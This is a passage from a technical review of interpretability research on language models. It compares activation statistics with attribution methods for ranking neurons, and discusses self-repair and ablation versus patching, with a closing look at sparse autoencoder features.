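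Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a model with a perplexity of 139,874 predicts worse than one that gives every token the same probability. Measured by perplexity, mean activation was hardly more useful than a random ranking, while integrated gradients did far better. Removing neurons by integrated gradients still badly damaged the model, reducing its average accuracy on eight standard tests from 67% to 38%. Accuracy fell to 30% with mean activation and 32% with random removal.

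The last column of the table shows how stable each ranking is, measured by the Spearman correlation (which compares two rankings) between scores computed from 8 passages and from all 128. High stability did not mean a ranking was reliable here, though researchers sometimes treat it as a sign of that. The rankings by Wanda and mean activation were almost perfectly stable, yet removing the rows they placed lowest left the model unable to predict text well. LRP had the least stable ranking, but removing rows by LRP gave a perplexity about 170 times lower than removing them by mean activation. Ranking by weight size gave the worst result, even though it uses no data and so cannot change with the sample.

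Stability can show that a researcher has collected enough data to estimate a statistic, but it says nothing about whether the statistic measures importance. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, the other of the two studies, use it in this more limited way. They found that scores from 100 of their 378 coding problems selected largely the same MLP neurons as the full set, with an overlap of 0.82. (The overlap is the number of neurons in both selections divided by the number in either.)

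Mean activation probably failed so badly partly because the single list pools quantities with very different roles and scales, including attention queries, the inputs to the MLP's nonlinearity and the MLP's final outputs. Two thirds of the rows belong to the gate and up projections, which together compute the activations of MLP neurons. Zeroing either of a neuron's two rows sets its activation to zero. A row of the down-projection computes one coordinate of the whole MLP's output, so zeroing it removes what every neuron in the layer adds to that coordinate. If these outputs tend to be small, ranking by mean activation will place them near the bottom, even though each one combines thousands of neurons.

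The overlaps between rankings fit this explanation. In the MLPs of Llama-3.1-8B, almost no rows were in both the lowest 30% by mean activation and the lowest 30% by the averaged attribution ranks. The overlap was 0.002, compared with 0.16 between mean activation and a random ranking. Reversing the mean-activation ranking would not help, because removing the top 5% of rows by mean activation was also catastrophic.

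Eswar and colleagues also tested how much the result depends on the number of rows removed from each layer. They removed as many rows from each layer as under integrated gradients, but chose them at random within the layer. Perplexity was 1,301, compared with 762,286 for rows chosen at random from the whole model and 97.8 for the rows with the lowest integrated-gradient scores. The corresponding losses (the logarithm of perplexity) are 7.2, 13.5 and 4.6. Removing the lowest-scoring rows therefore gave a loss 9.0 lower than removing rows at random from the whole model, with 6.4 of the difference due to how many rows were removed from each layer and 2.6 due to which rows were removed within it.

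When the number of rows per layer matched LRP's, choosing the rows at random gave a perplexity of 459, better than the 830 from choosing the rows LRP ranked lowest. Random choice also did better in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, with 649 against 724. Eswar and colleagues conclude that the distribution of rows across layers does not explain attribution's success, because neither control matched the averaged ranks' perplexity of 66.1. That conclusion is fair for the averaged ranks and for integrated gradients, but LRP's choice of rows within each layer seems not to have helped at this setting.

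Mean activation did identify removable rows in Google's Gemma-3-12B. Removing the lowest 10% left perplexity at 19.0 and average accuracy at 69.2%, the same as in the intact model. All three attribution rankings did worse at both 5% and 10%. The identical scores suggest that the removed rows had no effect when the model processed text. Gemma 3 can also process images, so these may be rows of its image encoder, which text would never activate. If so, their activation was exactly zero, the one case in which a statistic is sufficient evidence. But removing 15% of rows raised perplexity to 680, and removing 20% raised it to over 10 trillion.

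### Suppressing the highest-ranked neurons for coding

Wang and colleagues looked for neurons that support a particular skill, suppressed the highest-ranked ones, and checked whether performance on that skill fell more than on others. In MLPs, the units they studied are neurons as this report usually uses the term.

Their own score, RACE, is an activation statistic that also takes the neuron's output vector into account. At a given token, let u = Σ aⱼvⱼ be the MLP's total output and û the vector of length 1 in the same direction. Neuron j's alignment is

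eⱼ = aⱼ(vⱼ · û),

the length of the neuron's contribution along the direction of the total. Suppose three neurons contribute (4, 3), (0, 3) and (0, −3). The total is (4, 3), with length 5, so û is (0.8, 0.6) and the alignments are 5, 1.8 and −1.8. They always add up to the length of the total. If the output vectors of the last two neurons have the same length, these neurons have equal mean activation in absolute terms, but only the one that reinforces the layer's output scores positively.

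The researchers ran the model on problems from one domain and recorded the alignment at every token it generated. A neuron's score is a lower confidence bound on its mean alignment ē. With many observations this is approximately

ē − 1.645 s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation of the alignment and n the number of tokens. The full method uses a Bayesian model that also includes a weak prior, and sets negative scores to zero.

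Wang and colleagues intend the second term to favour neurons that contribute consistently. But s/√n measures uncertainty about the mean, which shrinks with more data even if the neuron is inconsistent. Their coding data contain 98,560 tokens, so the penalty is only about 0.5% of the standard deviation. A neuron with an alignment of 10 on 1% of tokens and 0 elsewhere would score about 0.095, and one with a constant alignment of 0.1 would score about 0.1. RACE is therefore close to a ranking by mean alignment here, and the two gave similar results. For MLP neurons selected for coding, RACE scored 2.91 and mean alignment scored 2.79 on the index described next.

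The index is meant to measure how specific the damage is:

index = log(Δ_T / (Δ_G + 0.01)), or 0 if this is negative.

Δ_T is the average relative loss of accuracy on two tests of the target skill, and Δ_G is the same average on four other tests. For coding, the target tests were MBPP+ and HumanEval+, which both require writing short Python programs. The researchers also used MBPP+ problems for scoring, but held out HumanEval+. The other four tests covered mathematics, science and general knowledge.

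They ranked the MLP neurons in Qwen3-4B by RACE, mean activation, AttnLRP (the version of LRP that Eswar and colleagues also used) and gradient times activation. For each method, they zeroed the five highest-ranked neurons in each of the 36 layers, which is 180 neurons or about 0.05% of all MLP neurons. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For the last row, they reversed RACE's sign to select neurons that consistently oppose their layer's output.

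| Ranking | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ | MATH-500 (mathematics) | MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 82.3 | 83.5 | 94.4 | 81.4 | |
| Mean activation | 81.8 | 3.7 | 93.4 | 81.2 | 2.22 |
| Gradient times activation | 10.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 15.3 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 74.9 | 83.5 | 95.0 | 81.8 | 1.15 |
| RACE | 74.3 | 0.0 | 92.8 | 81.8 | 2.91 |
| RACE with the sign reversed | 75.1 | 85.4 | 91.8 | 81.6 | 0.54 |

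Mean activation scores clearly higher on the index than both attribution methods. But gradient times activation scored 0.04 because the 180 neurons it selected were not specific to coding. Suppressing them severely reduced the model's performance on everything, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 94.4% to 1.8%. These neurons had the largest causal effects of any selection in the table, so the low score does not show that attribution is bad at finding neurons that matter.

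### The collapse on HumanEval+

Suppressing the neurons RACE selected reduced accuracy on HumanEval+ from 83.5% to zero, but on MBPP+ only from 82.3% to 74.3%. The larger drop on HumanEval+ is odd because the researchers chose the neurons for their activity on MBPP+. Wang and colleagues interpret the drop on HumanEval+, the held-out test, as evidence that the neuron scores capture coding in general. But the model still solved about three quarters of the Python problems in MBPP+, so it had not lost the ability to write Python.

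Three of their other results suggest that the suppressed neurons have a more general role. Suppressing them raised perplexity by 264% on MBPP+ but by 741% on Wikipedia text, so prediction worsened more outside the target domain. When the researchers instead suppressed five attention units per layer that RACE had selected for mathematics, HumanEval+ fell to 51.8% while MATH-500 stayed at 94.2%. And when they excluded neurons that also scored highly on Wikipedia text, the model still scored 82.9% on HumanEval+ with about ten MLP neurons per layer suppressed.

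The most likely explanation is that a few general-purpose neurons are needed for something specific to HumanEval+. Its prompts are longer and contain the beginning of a function for the model to complete, so the model might be failing to continue the function or to return its answer in a form that the test can run. This is an inference, since Wang and colleagues do not explain why the tests gave different results. Reading the failed answers would help to settle it, as would switching the 180 neurons back on one at a time, which might show that a single neuron causes most of the collapse.

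The ranking of methods depends heavily on HumanEval+, which accounts for all of mean activation's high score. If MBPP+ were the only target test, the index would be about 1.8 for AttnLRP, 1.2 for RACE and 0 for both mean activation and gradient times activation.

Even the drop on MBPP+ is hard to interpret, because Wang and colleagues did not suppress random neurons for comparison. AttnLRP, RACE and RACE with the sign reversed select neurons by very different criteria, yet suppressing the neurons selected by any of the three lowered the MBPP+ score to about 75%. Perhaps suppressing any 180 neurons would have had the same effect.

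### Filtering out neurons that are active on ordinary text

A neuron can have a high mean activation on code because it has a high mean activation on everything. Wang and colleagues address this with reference-set filtering. In each layer, they rank the neurons by the same score on two datasets, the target data and a reference dataset of Wikipedia text. They then go down the target ranking, skipping every neuron near the top of the reference ranking, until they have enough. Suppose a layer's target ranking begins with neurons 8, 3, 5, 9 and 2, and neurons 8 and 5 are also near the top for Wikipedia. A researcher who wants two neurons would take 3 and 9.

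LAPE makes a similar comparison, as do the control questions used by Yamamoto and colleagues. A rank-based filter is cruder because it discards a neuron that is near the top of both rankings, even if its score is ten times higher on code.

With the filter in place, the researchers suppressed the top 1% of MLP neurons in each layer of Qwen3-4B, about 97 per layer.

| Ranking, with filter | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ | MATH-500 | MMLU-Redux | Index |
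|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 11.4 | 12.2 | 88.7 | 82.6 | 2.22 |
| Gradient times activation | 23.8 | 19.5 | 79.2 | 78.5 | 1.29 |
| AttnLRP | 0.0 | 3.1 | 61.4 | 76.4 | 1.07 |
| RACE | 3.2 | 1.2 | 85.4 | 82.4 | 2.65 |

This is much better evidence than the unfiltered experiment, because scores on both coding tests fell sharply while general knowledge scores held up. Suppressing RACE's neurons raised perplexity by 77% on MBPP+, 24% on mathematics and under 3% on Wikipedia text. As the share of neurons suppressed rose from 0.1% to 1%, the MBPP+ score fell from 75.9% to 64.3%, 59.3%, 33.9% and finally 3.2%. Using a broad sample of web text instead of Wikipedia as the reference changed no test score by more than about 3 percentage points.

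Filtered mean activation did nearly as well as RACE here, but its results varied with the skill. When the researchers selected neurons for mathematics in the same model, mean activation scored 0 without the filter and 0.75 with it, while RACE scored 2.93 without it and 1.76 with it. In the larger OLMo-3.1-32B, the filtered scores for mathematics were again close, at 1.47 for mean activation and 1.65 for RACE. The researchers did not test gradient methods on that model. They estimate that scoring neurons with gradient methods in Qwen3-4B takes about 144 times as much computation as running the model on the text, while computing alignments takes 0.63 times as much. A statistic about as accurate as gradient methods would therefore save a lot of computation.

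Activation statistics can also identify neurons involved in a narrow behaviour, if the data are narrow enough. Wang and colleagues scored neurons using 1,000 Python statements containing a comprehension, a compact expression for building a list or similar object. Suppressing the top ten neurons per layer, after filtering, cut the number of MBPP+ answers with a comprehension from 55 to 16. Suppressing neurons selected for coding in general reduced it only to 44. The researchers say that the model's code stayed largely correct, but they measured this only on the answers that still contained a comprehension. Some of the altered programs they show no longer work because the model wrote a broken expression in place of a comprehension. Suppressing the neurons clearly affects comprehensions, but it may do so partly by destroying the model's ability to write them.

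### Reconciling the two studies

The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| | Eswar and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | rows of all attention and MLP matrices | MLP neurons, with attention units tested separately |
| Ranking | one list for the whole model | one list per layer |
| Removed | lowest 30%, about 413,000 rows | highest five per layer, 180 neurons |
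| Data for the scores | Wikipedia text | the model's answers to coding problems |
| Measure of success | little damage to general prediction | damage to coding relative to other skills |

The two findings may be compatible if a high mean activation is some evidence that a unit matters, but a low one is poor evidence that it does not. This is an inference from the published numbers, and neither team tested it. The best support comes from the other half of the experiment by Eswar and colleagues, in which they removed the highest-ranked rows. Removing the top 5% of rows by mean activation raised perplexity to 715,000, about the same as for integrated gradients (653,000) and far above the 101 for random rows.

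A plausible reason for the asymmetry is that removing a unit with large activations takes a large value out of the computation, and later layers have probably adapted to its presence. A unit with a low mean activation may be almost irrelevant, but it may also be rarely active and essential when it is, or have an output vector so long that even small activations have a large effect.

The comparison with random removal is uncertain because the random results varied widely. Eswar and colleagues removed the bottom 5% and the top 5% of a random ranking, which should do the same damage on average, but perplexity was 5,647 in one case and 101 in the other. A few rows may be so important that the result depends on whether a random set includes them. Perplexities above the size of the vocabulary are also a poor measure of relative importance, because a model at 653,000 is as useless as one at 715,000.

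The second likely cause of mean activation's failure is that it ranked the rows of all layers in a single list. Perplexity after random removal fell from 762,286 to 1,301 once integrated gradients set the number of rows removed from each layer, so much of the failure could come from removing too many rows from the wrong layers. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking each layer separately, because RACE scores rise with depth and a single list would have consisted mostly of late neurons. Amjad and colleagues met the same difficulty in image classifiers. But nobody has yet reported the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B after removing the rows with the lowest mean activation within each matrix, so the size of this effect is unknown.

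The choice of unit may matter as much as either of these, because deleting a down-projection row is very different from deleting an MLP neuron.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations with one experiment on the MLP neurons of a single model. They would score the neurons on general text and on code, using mean activation, activation frequency, RACE and integrated gradients. For each score, they would rank the neurons once across the whole model and once within each layer, then remove the top or bottom of each ranking in steps from 0.05% to 30%. For comparison with each set removed, they would separately remove at least ten random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. They would measure the loss on both kinds of text, because loss changes more smoothly than test accuracy and does not depend on answer format.

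If the single list was the main problem, removing the neurons with the lowest mean activation in each layer should do much less damage than removing the matched random sets. If mean activation is informative only at the top of the ranking, removing the lowest-ranked neurons should do about as much damage as removing random ones from the same layers, and removing the highest-ranked should do far more. If mean activation is informative at both ends of the ranking even in a single list, the failure in Llama was probably due to mixing different kinds of row.

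Another worthwhile experiment would be to ablate a few thousand randomly chosen neurons one at a time and correlate each neuron's statistics with the effect of ablating it. This is the most direct test of whether a statistic predicts a neuron's importance, and neither 2026 study did it. Its weakness is that ablating a single neuron may have almost no effect even if the model uses that neuron, which is why Amjad and colleagues removed neurons cumulatively.

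## Does removing a neuron measure its importance?

The experiments on selectivity and mean activation judge each statistic against ablation, so a statistic that ranks a neuron highly counts as wrong if removing that neuron does little damage. But later layers may compensate for the missing neuron, and the value that replaces its activation may do damage of its own. Activation patching can also give the opposite result for the same neuron. If ablation is a poor measure of importance, a statistic could fail to predict ablation damage and still be informative.

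### When later layers make up the loss

When the IOI researchers knocked out the heads that copy the correct name, backup heads took over part of the copying. McGrath and colleagues later found similar compensation in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). When they ablated whole layers of a language model on factual prompts, later layers changed their outputs in ways that offset the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes this result.

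Rushing and Nanda tested whether the same thing happens with single attention heads on ordinary text. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text, using a million tokens of training data for models such as Pythia-1B. Their measure was

self-repair = (change in the correct token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect).

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. This kind of repair occurred for many heads in the later layers of several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens, ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

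Part of the repair came from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by its size, ρ. Let ρ′ be the size after the ablation and ΔDE the change in the head's direct effect. If no later component changes its output, then

Δlogit = (ρ/ρ′ − 1) × logit + (ρ/ρ′) × ΔDE.

A head that promotes the correct token tends to write in a direction the residual stream already points in. Removing the head therefore shortens the stream, which makes ρ/ρ′ greater than 1 and amplifies everything that remains. If the correct logit is 15, ρ/ρ′ is 1.02 and ΔDE is −0.5, the two terms are +0.30 and −0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21 because the 2% change in scale offsets more than half the loss.

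Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. They estimate that normalisation contributes about 30%, but they call this a share of the head's direct effect in one place and of the self-repair in another, so the figure is only a rough guide. The contribution should also depend on what the experimenter measures, because the first term is proportional to the measured quantity. For the average IOI logit difference of 3.56, a 2% increase would add only 0.07.

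Neurons in the final MLP also contribute to the repair. Some of them subtract part of what a head adds, like the later layers in the earlier example that cut a direct effect of 2.0 to a total effect of 0.2. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and found that a few neurons often accounted for much of it. In Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired most among the layer's 11,008 offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons responsible varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that repaired most on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so a researcher cannot identify one set of neurons and correct for it on all text.

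Rushing and Nanda still think ablation can usually find the main parts of a circuit, because repair is incomplete and a few components matter far more than the rest. Those components should stand out even when repair hides part of their effect. This argument is good for circuit discovery but weaker for judging a statistic, because a correlation over thousands of neurons depends heavily on the neurons of middling importance, and uneven repair could easily change their order.

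### Damage from the replacement value

An ablation can also make a neuron look too important. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish between deletion, which removes information about the input, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Suppose a classifier relies on one component to tell two equally common inputs apart, and always gives the correct label a probability of 100%. Without that information, the best it can do is give each label 50%, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label 100% and the loss is infinite, even though the component carried the same information in both cases.

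It would be hard to avoid unnatural states altogether. Li and Janson point out that the other neurons in a layer almost determine any one neuron's activation, so nearly every edit creates a combination that no text would produce. They therefore look for the replacement that misleads later layers least. Optimal ablation sets a component to the constant

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(prediction with the component set to a, original prediction),

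where L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. No other constant can do less damage on average. A random replacement, drawn independently of the input, can't do less either, because its expected damage is an average over constants that are each at least as harmful as a*. In practice, the researchers start from the component's mean and improve the constant by gradient descent.

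The comparison covered the 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Its reference was counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's value with the value it takes on the same sentence with different names.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median component) |
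|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

For the median component, about nine tenths of the damage from zeroing could therefore be avoided without giving the model any more information about the input. The rankings also differed, and a correlation of 0.59 means that zero ablation and counterfactual ablation can produce considerably different lists of important components.

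The choice of removal method also affects where researchers locate a mechanism. In an experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson removed the subject of a sentence, then restored the outputs of five attention layers at a time at the last token. When they used random noise to remove the subject, no group of layers recovered more than 20.2% of the lost probability of the correct answer. When they used an optimal constant, layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant, so these middle layers seemed slightly relevant only when noise was used.

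Optimal ablation must show less damage than zero, mean or resample ablation, so less damage alone is not evidence that it measures importance better. Its agreement with counterfactual ablation is better evidence, though only for one task. Li and Janson acknowledge that the optimised constant may activate a mechanism the model doesn't normally use for the task, and that sometimes any constant will pass some misleading information to later layers. They tested whole heads and MLPs, not individual neurons.

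Both 2026 tests of mean activation set units to zero, which changes the units with the highest mean absolute activation the most, so spoofing may have affected the results. Repeating the experiments with mean or optimal ablation would show how much of the damage came from the size of the edit rather than the loss of information.

### Why patching and ablation can disagree

Even in a model with no self-repair and no spoofing, patching and ablation can give different answers. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a simplified network whose decision depends on the sign of a score,

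s(x) = b + Σᵢ βᵢaᵢ(x).

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, βᵢ is the amount that one unit of activation adds to the score, and b is everything else, which is the same for both prompts in the example below. (Khemais calls the neurons "carriers" and allows them to be any components that add to the residual stream.) Prompt A should get a positive score and prompt B a negative one. For neuron i in the run on B,

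- patching in its activation from A changes the score by βᵢ(aᵢ(A) − aᵢ(B));
- zeroing it changes the score by −βᵢaᵢ(B).

Patching depends on the difference between the neuron's activations on the two prompts, while zeroing depends only on its activation on prompt B. Either quantity can be large when the other is small.

Take two neurons with β = 1 and b = 0. Both have an activation of 1 on prompt A and −0.5 on prompt B, so the scores are 2 and −1 and both decisions are correct.

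| Edit to the run on prompt B | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | B |
| Patch one neuron from A | 0.5 | A |
| Zero one neuron | −0.5 | B |
| Zero both neurons | 0 | undefined |

Patching either neuron is sufficient to reverse the decision, but neither neuron is necessary for the original decision. Each neuron would therefore look decisive to a researcher who only patched and dispensable to one who only zeroed. Zeroing both leaves the score on the boundary. If b were 0.1 instead of 0, zeroing both would give a score of 0.1 and reverse the decision, while the results for single neurons would stay the same.

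Part of the disagreement comes from recording only the decision. Zeroing either neuron moves the score by 0.5, half its distance from the boundary, so an experimenter who measured the score would not have called either neuron dispensable. But the methods can still disagree when the score is recorded. Neuron C in the earlier toy model has the same activation on every input, so patching it has no effect, while zeroing it lowers the output by 0.5.

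Khemais defines ablation as an edit to the model's weights, but this doesn't cause the disagreement, because he proves that editing a single component's output weights has the same effect on everything downstream as removing the same part of its output during the run. The theorem does assume that ablating one component leaves the others' contributions unchanged, which is false for an attention head in a real transformer because the MLP in the same layer reads the head's output. In small transformers trained on a synthetic task, the simplified model's predictions tended to be worse where this interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83 over 39 ablations).

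### Ablation as a dose

Zeroing and patching set the same neuron to two different values. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such values on one scale. Let a be the neuron's activation on a prompt, a′ its activation on a partner prompt with the opposite answer, and m the midpoint between them. At dose λ, the experimenter sets the activation to

a(λ) = m + λ(a − a′)/2.

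A dose of +1 is normal operation. A dose of 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 inserts the partner's activation, as in ordinary patching. Conversely, any replacement value v corresponds to a dose of

λ = 2(v − m)/(a − a′).

In the two-neuron example, m is 0.25, so zeroing a neuron on prompt B gives a dose of +0.33. This is a third of the way from +1 to −1, so zeroing moved the score by 0.5, a third of the 1.5 that patching moved it.

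Zeroing a neuron can also overshoot. Suppose its activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. On a scale where a dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged and −1 swaps it for the other statement's, setting it to zero is a dose of −2 for the true statement, well past a full swap. For the false statement, it is a dose of +2, which strengthens the neuron's usual signal. The average effect over both statements would therefore be hard to interpret as the effect of deleting anything.

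A dose of +1 changes nothing, and a dose of −1 is a full swap. Mean ablation gives an average dose of about 0 if the reference data contain both classes equally. But the formula divides by a − a′, so a pair on which the neuron's activations barely differ can receive an extreme dose. Ahmad and colleagues recorded doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. Resampling from the same task gives a dose of roughly +1 or −1, with about equal probability.

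The researchers used the scale to study self-repair in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral). Each model had to judge whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted, and the researchers kept the pairs that the model judged correctly, 478 to 598 per model. They then measured the margin, which is the average logit of the words for the correct verdict minus the average logit of the words for the wrong one.

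The paper identifies one or two "core" MLP neurons in each model. Swapping the core's activations with the partner's lowered the margin by 53% to 57%, which the paper describes as the core's share of the total effect. But swapping every activation in the model would reverse the margin, a fall of 200%. The core therefore scores about 0.27 on the normalised patching scale, where 1 is the effect of swapping everything.

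The researchers then looked at how later units respond to the core. They chose these units from the model's weights, taking MLP neurons and similar directions in attention heads and MLPs whose output promotes or suppresses words like "true" or "fake". With the core held at a given dose, they replaced a later unit's activation with its value on the partner prompt, where the core received the mirror-image dose. The unit's contribution was the resulting fall in the margin. Between doses of −1 and +1 it followed roughly a straight line,

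contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core's dose. A unit with a positive slope γ is a relay, which passes on the core's signal, and one with a negative slope is a counterweight, which opposes it.

Suppose a counterweight has own = 0.2 and γ = −0.8. In normal operation it contributes −0.6, which works against the correct verdict. If an ablation takes the core to dose 0, the unit's contribution becomes +0.2. The unit's response to the core is the same in both runs, and the ablation only removed the signal it had been opposing. An experimenter who compared the runs would see its contribution rise by 0.8 and might wrongly conclude that the unit had compensated for the damage.

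The core could affect 81 later units. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½. The median error was 9% of the range over which the unit's contribution varied. If a unit were a backup that switched on only after serious damage, its contribution would instead have stayed flat and then risen. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads. Seven fitted the pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

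The weights partly predicted which units would respond most. The more closely a later unit's input weights aligned with the core's output vector, the steeper its slope tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. But the alignment did not predict whether the slope was positive or negative, and it correlated about as strongly with the unit's contribution in the unablated model as with the slope's steepness.

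These results are good evidence that much of the apparent repair in this task is opposition that was already present. They are also consistent with the anti-erasure neurons, which mostly worked against the correct token before the ablation. The dose account might also explain why self-repair is so noisy under resample ablation, because each random replacement would deliver a different dose. But ordinary text has no partner prompt from which to calculate a dose, so this remains a conjecture for Rushing and Nanda's data.

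One Qwen neuron in the paper goes from −5.7 to +8.7, but the second value comes from a dose of −7, far outside the range where the line holds. At −1, the neuron still contributes about −1.0, so it opposes the correct verdict less but doesn't yet support it. Five doses are also too few to rule out a slight curve. The researchers selected later units for their connection to words about truth, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other units. They acknowledge that some components might be inactive in normal operation and switch on only after an ablation, which would be self-repair in the original sense.

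A small ablation effect may be correct if later layers always counteract the neuron. For example, if they reduce its direct effect from 2.0 to 0.2, ablation correctly measures its total effect as 0.2 but understates its direct contribution.

### What a null result permits

An ablation with no measurable effect shows only that replacing the neuron's activation with the chosen value, on the tested inputs, did not detectably change the chosen measure of the output when the rest of the model could change in response. The model may still use the neuron, and further tests can check the most likely explanations for why the ablation had no measurable effect.

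| Possible reason for the null result | Test | Evidence for this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Another neuron can do the same job | Ablate both together | The joint loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses |
| The replacement was close to the normal activation | Vary the dose from +1 to −1 | The effect grows as the dose falls |
| Later layers offset the neuron's contribution | Measure its direct effect separately | The direct effect is much larger than the total effect |
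| The neuron is one of several substitutes | Patch in both directions | It restores the answer in a corrupted run, but corrupting it in a clean run does little |

Joint ablation identifies neurons D and E in the toy model, where removing either one alone has no effect but removing both has an effect of 3. Testing every pair is impractical in a large model, so researchers need a way to choose candidates. According to Ahmad and colleagues, Gong and colleagues (2026) first remove the components already known to matter, then look for others whose ablation now does more damage than before. This takes one additional run per candidate instead of one per pair.

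Varying the dose makes a null result more convincing, because an effect that stays at zero from +1 to −1 cannot be due to one badly chosen replacement value. The neuron's activations must clearly differ between the matched prompts, because otherwise even the full range of doses barely changes the activation and the test is uninformative.

In the two-neuron example, whether patching one neuron changes the decision depends on the direction of the patch. Inserting one activation from prompt A into the run on B raises the score from −1 to 0.5 and reverses the decision. Inserting one activation from B into the run on A lowers the score from 2 to 0.5 and leaves the decision unchanged. If patching a neuron has no effect in either direction, the neuron is neither one of two substitutes nor one of two components that are both required, at least for that contrast.

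A neuron that shows no effect when patched alone could still be one of three that determine the answer by majority. Patching its clean activation into a corrupted run would not restore the answer, because the other two neurons would still be corrupted. Corrupting it in a clean run would also leave the answer unchanged. The researcher would have to patch two of the three at once to see any change.

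## Does what activates an SAE feature show what it does?

Researchers usually describe an SAE feature, like a neuron, from the texts on which it is most active. Many then use the description to choose which features to ablate, or to amplify while the model generates text (steering). Steering this way assumes that amplifying a feature that is active on text about hair will make the model write about hair. Frequency, the simplest activation statistic, gives some reason to doubt this.

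### Dead and dense features

The average frequency of the features in an SAE dictionary is L0, the average number active per token, divided by the number of features. A dictionary of 16,384 features with 256 active per token has an average frequency of 1.6%, whatever the model computes. A frequency of 1.6% for one feature therefore means little without comparison to the frequencies of other features in the same dictionary.

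A dead SAE feature is never active on a given dataset, so ablating it changes nothing on that dataset, as with a dead neuron. Unlike a dead neuron, however, it mainly reflects how the SAE was trained, not a property of the model studied. Researchers treat dead features as wasted capacity and often add a term to the training loss to reduce their number.

Dense SAE features are harder to interpret. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, define them as active on more than 10% of tokens ("latent" means an SAE feature). Other researchers had suspected that these were by-products of training and had tried to suppress them with a penalty. To test this, Sun and colleagues removed the directions of an SAE's dense features from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer dense features. Removing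 an equal number of non-dense directions did not have this effect. If training produced dense features regardless of the data, the new SAE should have developed others. The result does not show that the model uses these directions.

Many dense features also come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues score this as

sᵢ = the largest value, over all other features j, of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ),

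where e and d are the encoder and decoder directions. If both cosines are −0.97, the score is 0.94. Most features with a frequency above 30% scored over 0.9. A likely reason is that the activation of an SAE feature cannot be negative. If the residual stream has a value of 3 along some direction on one token and −2 on another, the SAE needs one feature for the positive values and one for the negative values. If the value is never near zero, one of the two is active on every token, so at least one has a frequency of 50% or more.

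The researchers sorted dense features into six classes, using a different test for each.

| Class | What it represents or affects | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
| Meaningful words | nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | part of speech predicts activity with an AUC of about 0.8 for many features in early layers |
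| Context-binding | a topic that differs from text to text | steering changes which topic the model continues with |
| Nullspace | directions with little direct effect on the logits | ablation changes how uncertain the prediction is |
| Alphabet | next tokens that begin with a certain letter | at least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens share the letter |
| Principal component | the direction in which activations vary most | cosine similarity above 0.75 with that direction |

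The classes explain fewer than half of the dense features. Only the tests for context-binding and nullspace features intervene on the model. The tests for position and meaningful-word features measure correlations, and the test for alphabet features uses only the weights.

The nullspace features show why a feature's frequency and activating texts can be insufficient to show what it does. Sun and colleagues found these features hard to interpret from the tokens they were active on, and the tokens they promoted were mostly uninterpretable too. But ablating one pair clearly lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, making the model more certain. The effect shrank considerably when the researchers held the scale of the final normalisation step fixed, so the pair seems to work like the confidence-regulating neurons in GPT-2. Other nullspace features had a negligible effect on entropy.

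### Clear descriptions and poor steering in a radiology model

A clear description of what activates a feature does not guarantee that the feature has a matching effect. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the middle layer of MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. GPT-4o described each feature from 50 examples, and a language model then used the description to predict whether the feature would be active on new examples. The researchers scored these predictions by F1.

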